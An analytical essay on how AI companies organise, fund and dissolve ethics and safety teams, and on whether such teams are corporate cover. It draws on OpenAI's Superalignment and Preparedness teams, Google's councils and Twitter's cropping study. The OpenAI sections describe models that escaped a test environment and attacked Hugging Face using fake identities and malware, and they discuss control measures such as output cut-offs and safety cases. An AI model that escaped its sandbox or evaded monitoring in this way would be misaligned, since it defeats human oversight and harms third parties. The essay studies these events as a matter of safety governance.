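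Gebru deliberately used publicity this way. She told Bloomberg that when she could not change something from inside Google, "sometimes our strategy was to get papers out externally", and the attention would then change things internally. Google's review of sensitive topics is more significant for this reason, because it gave the staff who would have to deal with any embarrassment a chance to prevent it. More recently, publicity may have loosened some of Google's restrictions. Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, reports that the company reversed its position on silencing former staff after Sofia Liguori resigned. Liguori has spoken publicly about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government.

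Things that embarrass a company are often harmful too. Microsoft's team predicted in 2022 that artists would object to image generators, and in February 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of a different generator, for allegedly using more than 12 million of its images without permission. A team that took up this issue because of the likely bad press would have been working on a real problem. Reporters and campaigners can also find harms that a company's own tests missed, because they talk to people the company never meets. They are much less help with harms whose victims don't know the cause, or with disasters that haven't happened yet, such as the hospital attack.

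Managers in a policy department could still rank Risk B far higher than its expected cost to the company would justify, because officials ask about such disasters. This matters for the team Google moved into global affairs. Google told the team that its research focus would not change, and Blueprint for Free Speech notes that the company denied the move would affect its safety programmes. The promise to the team is easy to believe where its weapons tests are concerned.

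A safety team may find it harder to keep support for its studies of how chatbots affect users psychologically, because those effects can build up slowly and are difficult to trace to one product. If the team's priorities shift, its weapons tests will probably continue as before, while the studies of users become fewer, take longer to approve, or stay inside the company.

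## Safety teams placed inside research: OpenAI

Since 2023, OpenAI has had several safety teams that it classed as technical research, and most lasted no longer than the ethics teams at other companies. If safety work is weak because companies class it as ethics or reputation management, these teams should have had more influence and lasted longer.

### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people before anyone built such systems. The team was very well placed. One of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever, was OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and the other, Jan Leike, was a well-known alignment researcher. OpenAI also publicly pledged 20% of its computing power to the work. The legal website Lawfare pointed out that this was a serious promise from a company whose main expense is computing.

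The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be delivered over four years. If OpenAI's total supply grew fivefold in that time, a fifth of the 2023 supply would be 4% of the total. The announcement set no yearly amounts, so the team could not point to a missed deadline.

According to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, Fortune later reported that the Superalignment team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever, and wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" to do its research. OpenAI dissolved the team when they left, about ten months after it was formed.

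Leike blamed the company's priorities. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about what mattered most (Fortune, 2024). Most heads of research think they have too few processors, but Leike's complaint is stronger evidence because, unlike most of them, he could compare what his team received with a public pledge.

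The shortage may have had another cause. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and Altman was back within a week. A team whose co-leader had tried to fire the chief executive might have had trouble getting processors in any department. That wouldn't explain why other safety researchers left too. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more who had left, including John Schulman, another co-founder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that communications and lobbying staff were influencing what the company's researchers could publish. Google's researchers had met the same problem, and at both companies, working in a research division did not keep the reputation departments out of the researchers' work.

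### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team, where OpenAI's economists first worked, was less technical. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, described its job as thinking about policies to help both the company and society. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024, when Brundage resigned after more than six years. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage on AI governance and policy, left soon afterwards and gave the closure as one of her reasons.

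Superalignment did technical research and AGI Readiness worked mostly on policy, but OpenAI closed both as soon as their leaders left. OpenAI could have appointed new heads if it had wanted the programmes to continue. A team may be easier to close when its leader leaves, because nobody senior is left to argue for it.

Brundage cited limits on publishing as one reason for leaving. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for artificial general intelligence, and he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right about their view, they closed the team even though they agreed with its main conclusion.

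### Preparedness

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in late 2023 to find out whether its models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Unlike Superalignment, the team had a written procedure connecting its results to the company's decisions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* prohibits the company from releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It requires such safeguards during development for a model with "Critical" capability, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

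Testers supply the evidence, and the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The testers have a fixed place in the process, but neither they nor the advisory group can give final approval.

The team lost two leaders within a year. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, ran it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had earlier led Facebook's Responsible AI team, succeeded him. Quiñonero left the role in the spring of 2025 to work on healthcare, describing himself as an intern. A spokesperson then said that OpenAI had spread its preparedness work across several teams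 and put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance.

That same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI called such descriptions unfair and said its practices were still rigorous. It also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. A company can keep a written procedure but give its testers very little time to carry it out, or decide that the procedure doesn't apply to a product.

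### The changes of July 2026

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily took over. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

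The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. In The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI says the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improving AI all report to Jain.

The two sides agree on much of the arrangement. Separate senior researchers within existing teams are responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. Nobody seems to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, stayed to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The two sides disagree mostly about whether a few specialists with the same manager count as a team. OpenAI had described a similar arrangement in April 2025, so the work may have been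 spread across teams for much of the time that outsiders thought of Preparedness as a single unit.

It matters more whether someone still reads all the results together. By OpenAI's account this would be Jain, who must also run the rest of the safety organisation. She had fewer experienced colleagues than Heidecke did, because Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left in July.

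### The head of ethics

Tom's Guide (*OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*) and other outlets reported that Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in August 2026 after less than a year. Her case shows only how long one person with "ethics" in her title stayed at a company where other people did safety work under technical titles. It is unclear whether she worked in policy, legal, research or another department, so her case can't show what happens to an ethics post in a particular one.

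| Post at OpenAI | Holder | Time in post | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Sutskever and Leike | About 10 months | Both left, and OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Preparedness | Mądry | Under a year | Moved to AI reasoning |
| Preparedness | Quiñonero | About 8 months | Moved to healthcare |
| Preparedness | Scandinaro | About 5 months | Moved to self-improving AI |
| Safety systems | Heidecke | 2 years | Left |
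| Ethics | Bakalar | Under a year | Left |
| Chief revenue officer | Denise Dresser | 8 months | Left |

Bakalar's tenure was ordinary by these standards. Of the technical safety posts in the table, only Heidecke's was held by anyone for more than a year. The chief revenue officer, whose job was tied directly to the company's income, lasted eight months.

OpenAI was preparing to go public, and a dozen executives had left in 2026 by Business Insider's count. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites an anonymous source who said people saw the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Anyone close to the remaining leaders would have good reason to describe the departures that way. But the heads of revenue and applications left in the same weeks, so the ethics and safety exits are weak evidence that OpenAI singled out that kind of work.

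As the table shows, all three heads of Preparedness moved to other work at OpenAI, much as most of Meta's Responsible Innovation staff had moved to product teams. This suggests that a technical background protects a safety researcher's career, since many parts of an AI company can use a machine-learning researcher, while an ethicist may have no other role to move into. But it does little for the safety work the researcher leaves behind.

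### The case for integration

Chen's memo gave OpenAI's reason for the merger. He wrote that safety work should be part of developing the most advanced models and should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping" the main decisions about models, products and launches.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited use by OpenAI staff, in ways the existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and worked on the model's alignment and monitoring. A safety team that saw only finished products would have learned about these failures much later, perhaps from customers.

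Integration can also give safety staff more technical credibility. Developers may find it harder to dismiss a warning from a colleague who helped build the model and can propose a change to the next training run than one from someone who has never trained a model. Safety staff who take part in launch planning can also raise problems early, which the ethics staff in the interview studies had wanted to do.

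The best reply is Superalignment's history. Its leaders had as much technical credibility as anyone in the field, and one of them was the company's chief scientist, yet they couldn't get the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised. The wording of Chen's memo is also a problem, because a "role in shaping" a decision doesn't include a right to refuse. Critics of the merger argue that a safety team has less power to delay a product if it reports to research. Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety, so she can settle a conflict between them without the chief executive hearing of it.

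### The case for independence

An independent team is freer to deliver bad news because its managers don't need the model to succeed. Suppose a tester finds, four days before release, that a model can break into well-defended computers. If the tester's manager has spent a year working towards that release, they will probably ask for another test before passing on the result. The request is reasonable, but a manager who hoped the result would go away would make the same one.

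Formal independence doesn't remove this pressure, because the head of a separate safety department may also report to a chief executive who wants the release. People outside a project can also lose access to the model, as the staff whom Google moved to global affairs feared. OpenAI has tried to address the problem with committees. Its Safety Advisory Group draws on several departments, and the board's committee sits above the managers. Altman was on the board's committee when OpenAI set it up in May 2024, but by September he had left and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair, which made it more independent. But the committees depend on the evidence they receive, most of which comes from people in research.

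The other argument for independence is that one team should be responsible for assessing all of a model's risks together. For example, a cyber specialist might find that a model can exploit weak servers, but not worry because it runs in a sealed test environment. A colleague who studies self-improvement might find that the same model will pursue a goal for days and try odd routes when the obvious one fails, which seems harmless if the model can't hack anything. Each specialist could approve the model, even though their combined findings suggest it might break out of its test environment.

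OpenAI's models did escape from a test environment, and they went on to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, over the internet. They worked together over months, used fake identities and planted malicious software before anyone caught them. A former employee had told Obsolete in 2025 that information about safety procedures was "very siloed", and that it was never clear what the company had promised or who was working on it. In roughly those conditions, nobody would connect two worrying findings.

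But a single owner might not have prevented the breakout. Preparedness had a head from February to July 2026, and OpenAI still took months to discover what its models were doing. The Next Web argues that a central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on".

The arguments conflict less than they seem to, because testers need to be close to the models, and someone who doesn't depend on the release needs the power to stop it. OpenAI's written procedure comes close to meeting both needs, but its leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations. Google moved its responsibility team out of its research lab weeks after OpenAI's merger, and it too said that the change would help safety staff inform decisions about its models. If both companies are right that these opposite moves have the same benefit, the benefit probably depends mostly on something other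 than the move.

### Two pauses and a cancelled launch

In the months after the merger put safety under research, OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced work. This is the strongest evidence against critics who say the merger removed the safety teams' power to delay anything.

The first pause came on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed it to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety, a change Leike had wanted two years earlier.

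OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and lasted until 1 October. It covered the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. At about the same time, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's safety tests.

These decisions were expensive, and a company that cared only about appearances could have found cheaper ones. But the August pause was not especially prompt. On 25 July, Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts already thought the Hugging Face attack put OpenAI's models at the Critical level, where the company had pledged to stop development until it had better controls. OpenAI announced its slowdown more than three weeks later. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was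 the company's first model at that level, and by 11 September customers were using it. The framework allows this if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's own leaders were responsible for judging whether they were.

The company had other reasons to slow down. Members of Congress had written to demand answers about rogue AI agents, and 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI as it prepared to sell shares. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training may have freed processors to serve customers, so the September pause could have been less of a sacrifice than it seemed. The shortage came too late to explain the August pause.

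OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision, which could have been Glaese's staff, the board's committee, or Altman after a week of bad press. The cancelled launch is better evidence that safety staff had influence, because OpenAI attributed it to a failed test rather than to an attack that outsiders already knew about.

### Robinson's criticism

David Robinson resigned around the time the second pause ended, and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led transparency work on its safety team. He also led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

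Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, its practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The arithmetic supports his argument even if each launch is fairly safe. If every launch had a 2% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one over 12 launches would be 22%. That risk may be acceptable when a serious failure means a rude chatbot, but it is much less acceptable when it means that a model has attacked another company.

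Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

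Robinson knew more than most people about the gap between what OpenAI tested and what it told the public, and he doesn't seem to have held a grudge against his colleagues. But someone who writes safety reports may see little of how executives decide whether to launch, and people who resign over a problem have usually concluded that it is serious. The pauses are also consistent with his argument, since OpenAI stopped work both times only after a model had got out, which falls short of his standard.

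On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published early guidelines for *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants use them. In a safety case, the people who want to continue must show why they should, whereas in the usual way of testing a model, testers must find a reason to stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that the company should require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

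By November OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It trains its most advanced models without live access to the internet, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are at least the beginnings of the layers of backup that Robinson asked for. The rules would be more convincing if the people who judged a safety case didn't work for the people who wrote it. Under the July merger, both groups could report to Glaese.

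### The label, the reporting line or the executives' priorities

The ethics label explains little of what happened at OpenAI. Superalignment had a technical mandate and famous researchers, but OpenAI gave it far too little computing power and closed it within a year. If managers respect technical safety work more than ethics, that respect didn't get the team enough computing power or keep it open. Five months later, OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, which did policy work, in much the same way.

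Reporting lines are a slightly better explanation. A safety team inside research can test unfinished models, and OpenAI could hardly have rated Astra as Critical before its release without that access. But Superalignment was inside research in 2024 and couldn't get its processors. The merged organisation was also inside research in the autumn of 2026, when the company stopped training twice. Something other than placement must have changed to produce such different results.

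The executives' priorities are the most likely explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that Altman told the New Yorker "my vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety. He had also told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. By September 2026 he was discussing a joint pause with rival companies, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI had reorganised in July, but the Hugging Face attack is a much more obvious reason for this change of tone.

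This explanation can easily become circular. If an observer infers the executives' priorities from their decisions and then uses those priorities to explain the same decisions, no evidence could count against the theory. Altman's and Pachocki's statements provide evidence separate from the decisions, though executives also choose their words for an audience. Priorities and procedures also affect each other. OpenAI had written down the Critical threshold long before Astra reached it, which made the result harder for its leaders to ignore.

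The share of computing power that OpenAI's safety teams receive would be a better measure of its support for them than its statements. OpenAI could publish that share each quarter, which would show whether the teams kept the resources it moved to them in August once training resumed. It promised the Superalignment team 20%, but nobody outside the company could check whether the team received it.

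## Are these teams cover for the company?

OpenAI could take credit as soon as it promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the company's computing power, long before anyone could know whether the team had received it. Some critics of the industry say companies likewise benefit from having an ethics or safety team whatever the team achieves, so they have little reason to make it effective.

### The charge, premise by premise

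The argument starts in the late 2010s, when a run of scandals over disinformation, privacy and biased algorithms turned many journalists, legislators and employees against technology companies. Companies and governments responded partly by publishing AI principles. Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent sets, two of them from 2014 and 16 from 2018.

The second premise is that a visible team relieves this pressure, and the third is that it does so whether or not it gets results. Outsiders can see that a company has hired ethicists, but not which products the ethicists changed. The critics conclude that a company can keep its team weak while the pressure lasts and close it afterwards.

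Whether a company gains more from a weak safety team or a strong one can depend on whether outsiders can tell them apart. In an invented example, a company faces a 20% chance of a new law that would cost it $500 million. Announcing a safety team lowers the chance to 15%, which is worth $25 million to the company. A weak team costs $3 million, and a strong one costs $20 million, mostly in delayed launches. If legislators can't tell the difference, the weak team leaves the company $22 million better off and the strong team only $5 million. If legislators check, and only a strong team impresses them, the weak team loses the company $3 million and the strong team still leaves it $5 million better off. The company's best choice switches from the weak team to the strong one, even though its executives care about safety no more than before.

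The evidence that these teams relieve pressure is patchy. Green cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley in which speakers at ethics events routinely presented ethics as self-regulation that would keep the government away. That shows what people in the industry hoped ethics would do, but not that it swayed any legislator.

There is more evidence about employees, whose protests helped push Google out of Project Maven. Kim (2025), in *The Internal Effects of Corporate "Tech Ethics"*, interviewed 32 professionals at large American technology companies. Those who trusted their employer's ethics programme tended to think the company had dealt adequately with its scandals, while those who doubted it reported more moral unease. But people may believe both things because they already like their employer, in which case the programme didn't reassure them.

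### Why a weak office can satisfy everybody

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations set up many departments and procedures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. A company without safety rules or a safety department looks negligent to insurers and courts, so it needs both even if nobody enforces the rules.

The expected procedures often get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations usually deal with this by decoupling, which means they keep the formal structure, let staff work as they see fit, and avoid inspecting the results too closely because that would expose the gap between the structure and the work. One of their examples was hospitals that try to ignore information about cure rates.

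An ethics team can serve as cover for a company without anyone lying. In Meyer and Rowan's account, decoupled organisations run on good faith. Managers trust the professionals they hire, outsiders trust the managers, and people avoid awkward questions out of politeness. The professionals may also work hard behind the scenes to get good results. So although the interview studies amply confirm that ethics teams are sincere, this doesn't show that the teams aren't cover.

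The theory applies best where results are hard to judge. This is often true of safety work, because a disaster that didn't happen leaves no record. But when a company tests whether a model helps novices grow a virus, another laboratory can check the result, which isn't possible for a conversation with a designer about fairness. Technical testing should therefore be somewhat harder to decouple than ethics advice, if the theory is right.

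Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, explained in 1992 how legislation can encourage employers to set up symbolic offices. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises her starting point as the Civil Rights Act's ban on discrimination at work, which the Act did not clearly define. Employers had to decide what counted as discrimination and how to measure their own compliance. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote policies, which they could show to a court. Edelman later argued that judges often cleared employers who did discriminate, based on very weak evidence that they had meant to comply. An office could therefore protect an employer in court without changing whom the employer hired or promoted.

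### The critics of ethics washing

*Ethics washing* means using ethics staff, principles or boards to appear responsible without changing decisions. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that "ethics" had become the new name for industry self-regulation. Wagner described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing that the company behaved ethically. She took no responsibility and blamed the British government for a scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people had changed hands without a legal basis.

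Wagner proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethics programme seriously:

- Everyone with a stake in the technology takes part early and regularly.
- An independent outside body oversees the programme.
- The company explains how and why it reached its decisions.
- It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify its choice of them.
- It doesn't use ethics as a substitute for human rights.
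- It states how its commitments relate to the law, and what happens when the two conflict.

Most of the teams in the earlier cases would fail on outside oversight alone. But the six conditions mostly concern how a company designs its programme. A company could meet all of them and still release something harmful, and a confidential reviewer who stopped ten dangerous products would fail several.

Green makes the broader criticism that companies turn questions about power and profit into questions about good design, which their own engineers can then answer. Green cites Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had only four ethicists among its 52 members. Metzinger's task was to draft "red lines" that AI should never cross, and industry representatives removed them. He concluded that the industry was using ethics debates as "elegant public decorations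 for a large-scale investment strategy". The episode is good evidence that companies resist binding limits. It is weaker evidence about safety teams, because the group advised a government and did not review products.

Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022), in *Economies of Virtue*, treat ethics as a form of capital that companies can acquire and use like other assets. A company pays for research, conferences or ethicists. Universities get money and prestige, researchers get jobs, and the company gets a better reputation, which may protect it from criticism that would threaten its profits. Ethics stays valuable to the company only while its effects on the business stay small. Phan and colleagues cite Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru as an example of what happens when research crosses that limit.

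This theory could become impossible to refute. If a company keeps a critic, a believer can say the critic must be harmless, and if it fires one, that the critic must have been a threat. Believers need to say what would count against the theory, such as a company continuing to pay for work that costs it a lot of money. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that critics live off the same economy. Their own book grew out of a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars, and they had noticed how easy it was to get funding for AI ethics.

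### Three versions of the charge

People who call a safety team "cover" may mean different things. One is that executives created the team to deflect criticism and never wanted it to change much. Another is that legislators or employees relax because the team exists while the products stay the same, even though the staff, and perhaps the executives, are sincere. The mildest is that the team is merely ineffective, changing little and reassuring nobody outside.

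The remedies also differ. More money and authority might help a team that is merely ineffective, but would do little for one whose executives want it to fail. If a sincere team serves as cover, the most useful reform may be to show its results to outsiders. Whether these teams are cover may also vary by company, since *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (Taylor and Dencik, 2020) found considerable differences in how firms used ethics.

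| Evidence | Meant as cover | Works as cover despite sincere staff | Merely ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to launches | Cheap ones only | Few, though staff push for more | Few |
| Unwelcome findings | Managers block them | Staff report them and little happens | Staff produce few, or nobody reads them |
| Budget after public attention fades | Falls quickly | Falls, or continues out of habit | Has little to do with attention |
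| Public use of the team | Company cites it when opposing new rules | Company or outsiders cite it as reassurance | Hardly anyone mentions it |

A team that does its job should look different from all three columns. Its records would include launches that the company delayed or changed even though this hurt the business, and a finding dated before each decision. It would also publish results that embarrass its employer. *Economies of Virtue* (Day, 2022), which summarizes a reading group's discussion of an article by Phan and colleagues, suggests that a company may allow general criticism of the industry but not of its own newest technology. So a paper about bias in another company's product is only weak evidence that a team is doing its job.

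The budget test is most informative after reporters have stopped asking about a team, because a company can easily fund one while it is getting press attention. An investigator also has to allow for cuts that affected everybody. None of these tests can fully distinguish a team that executives meant as cover from one that became cover by accident. To do that, an investigator would need the executives' own messages from when they set the team up.

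### Twitter's cropping tool

Defenders of corporate ethics teams often cite Twitter's META team, which published evidence of bias in a photo-cropping tool that the company then largely dropped. Twitter had introduced the tool in 2018. It predicted which part of a photo people would look at first and centred the preview there. In autumn 2020, users complained that it favoured white faces over Black ones and sometimes cropped pictures of women to their bodies.

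Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) replied on 1 October that the company's tests had shown no racial or gender bias. Testers had put two faces in one image, recorded which one the tool selected, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. Twitter promised a more rigorous analysis and less reliance on automatic cropping.

Two META researchers and a colleague from another team then ran a larger test. An unbiased tool would have chosen each group's faces half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported an 8% departure from parity in favour of women over men, and 4% in favour of white people over Black people. The racial gap was 7% among women and 2% among men. The researchers found little evidence for the other complaint. Only about three in every 100 images of each sex were cropped around something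 other than the head, usually a detail such as the number on a sports shirt.

The earlier test was probably too small. In 200 trials, chance alone typically moves the result by about 3.5 percentage points, so the testers could easily have missed a racial gap of 4%. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) called the disparities systematic, and the team released its code so that others could check. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an outside audit of tools at Twitter, Google and Apple, also reports racial and gender biases.

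Twitter's META team clearly passes the test of unwelcome findings. Its study of Twitter's own product undermined a public statement the company had made less than eight months earlier.

The change to the product is weaker evidence than people often assume. It began with complaints from users, and Twitter had promised to cut back on automatic cropping before META's study. Twitter began testing uncropped photos in March 2021 and had already given everyone the new display by the time it published the results on 19 May. The researchers may have strengthened the case internally. They argued that even a tool that treated everyone equally would take a choice away from users, and Twitter agreed that people should decide how to crop their own pictures.

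Showing whole photos also cost Twitter little, since users liked it and cropping earned no obvious revenue. An executive who wanted cover might welcome a frank study of a minor fault, because admitting it makes the company look trustworthy about larger ones. A finding against the system that ranked posts would have been a much tougher test, because the company's advertising income depended on that system. The budget test is of little use in META's case, since a new owner closed the team.

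### Google's Responsible Innovation team

Google's Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed projects inside the policy department until January 2024, has almost the opposite record to META's. It reportedly stopped commercially promising image generators and voice tools, so it did more than META to change launches, at least if the team made those decisions itself. But its reviews were internal, so outsiders can't tell whether it produced findings that Google would not have wanted published.

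The timing of the team's breakup doesn't fit the charge that it was cover very well. Critics say a company closes its team once the pressure falls, but Google broke this one up when public concern about AI was high, in the same month that its chief executive put responsible AI at the top of the year's priorities. A company worried mainly about appearances would have chosen a time when the public was less concerned. Confidential reviews are also a poor way to reassure the public, although Google could still mention in general terms that it carried them out.

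Executives do not seem to have intended either team purely as cover. It is harder to rule out that each team worked as cover for some other part of the business, because nobody has shown whether the teams led legislators or employees to treat Twitter or Google more leniently.

### The council that lasted nine days

In 2019 Google tried to set up a body that outsiders could see. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced on 26 March that eight experts from outside the company would advise it on difficult questions such as facial recognition. They would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. Kent Walker, who announced the council, was president of global affairs, so it began in a reputation function.

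The council never met. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew on 30 March. Two days later, thousands of employees circulated a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, over her comments about transgender people and immigration, according to *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* in Becker's Hospital Review. Time reports that critics outside the company joined in. On 4 April Google ended the council, saying in a note added to the original announcement that it couldn't work as planned "in the current environment".

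The obvious reading supports the critics. Google created a visible body and dropped it as soon as it attracted bad publicity instead of reducing it. If Google had mainly wanted advice, it could have replaced a member or two, waited a month and held the first meeting.

Joanna Bryson, one of the eight members, gives a different account in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019). She expected to spend the whole first meeting looking for weaknesses in a draft policy on face recognition. The Google staff she had talked to seemed deeply disturbed by what the technology could do. Google also told the members it had chosen them partly because they were likely to be forceful and critical, and it promised to publish a summary of what they said, which companies that want cover don't usually do.

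But four days of meetings a year is very little time, and Google's announcement gave the members no power to block anything. The council could have improved a policy or two and still had no way to find out whether Google followed them.

The council ended because of criticism of its members, before they could offer any criticism of their own. The case therefore can't show how Google would have responded to them, but it does show that a body set up in public is fragile. The employees who signed the petition presumably wanted a more credible council, but they ended up with no council. Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions. The best clue to its intentions would be whether it put the face recognition policy through an equally demanding review in private.

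### What the critics may be missing

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is common but argues that the reaction has gone too far. Critics have started to treat moral philosophy itself as public relations, a rival to political organising, or idle theory about problems that need practical answers, which Bietti calls "ethics bashing". People can use moral reasoning to question any arrangement, including self-regulation, and they need it to judge that a company's ethics programme is a sham.

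This is a good defence of ethics as an activity, but it does little to defend any particular team, because a company can hire excellent philosophers and ignore them.

There is also a historical defence of these teams, which is that offices founded for appearances can outgrow that purpose. Kelly and Dobbin's *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* describes how American employers hired antidiscrimination specialists in the 1970s, when the government was actively enforcing the law but its requirements were unclear. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration cut back enforcement. Employers could have closed the programmes then if they had been nothing but cover, but the programmes turned into diversity management instead.

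Dobbin and Sutton found something similar in data from 279 organisations. New laws had prompted employers to create personnel, antidiscrimination, safety and benefits departments. Over time, middle managers stopped linking these departments to the law and began justifying them in purely economic terms.

A department that survives in this way can gain influence. Its staff learn how the organisation works, make allies, keep records and can quote the company's own promises back to its executives. Managers who have consulted an office for ten years may keep doing so even after forgetting why they started. But a department can survive without gaining power, and one that has to prove its economic value may drop the work that costs its employer money. Among the AI teams, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI has developed furthest in this way. Most of the others closed too early for anyone to know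 what they might have become.

### The same argument about frontier laboratories

At the companies that build the most capable models, much of the argument is now about *safety frameworks*, documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in which a company explains how it will test and control dangerous models. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, over half of them that year. Many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary.

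Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 of the frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they are more concerned that the commitments are too vague to predict what a company will do or to check afterwards whether it did what it promised. Meanwhile, legislators have begun to build the frameworks into reporting requirements. This looks a lot like the process Edelman described, in which organisations define compliance for themselves and the law then accepts their definition.

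The update to the *International AI Safety Report* also cites a study of how well AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments. They did best on measures such as watermarks, which show that a machine made an image, and worst on protecting their models' weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Outsiders can look for a watermark, but they can't inspect a company's defences against theft. The results are consistent with companies putting their effort where people can see it, but they are only suggestive, because watermarks may also be cheaper and easier.

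OpenAI's decisions in the autumn of 2026 are evidence that these teams are more than cover. The company cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed its safety tests, and a team meant only as cover should never produce such a costly, documented change. The cancellation is also a counterexample to the idea that ethics and safety keep their value to a company only while they have little effect. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time, and the budget test can't begin until that scrutiny fades.

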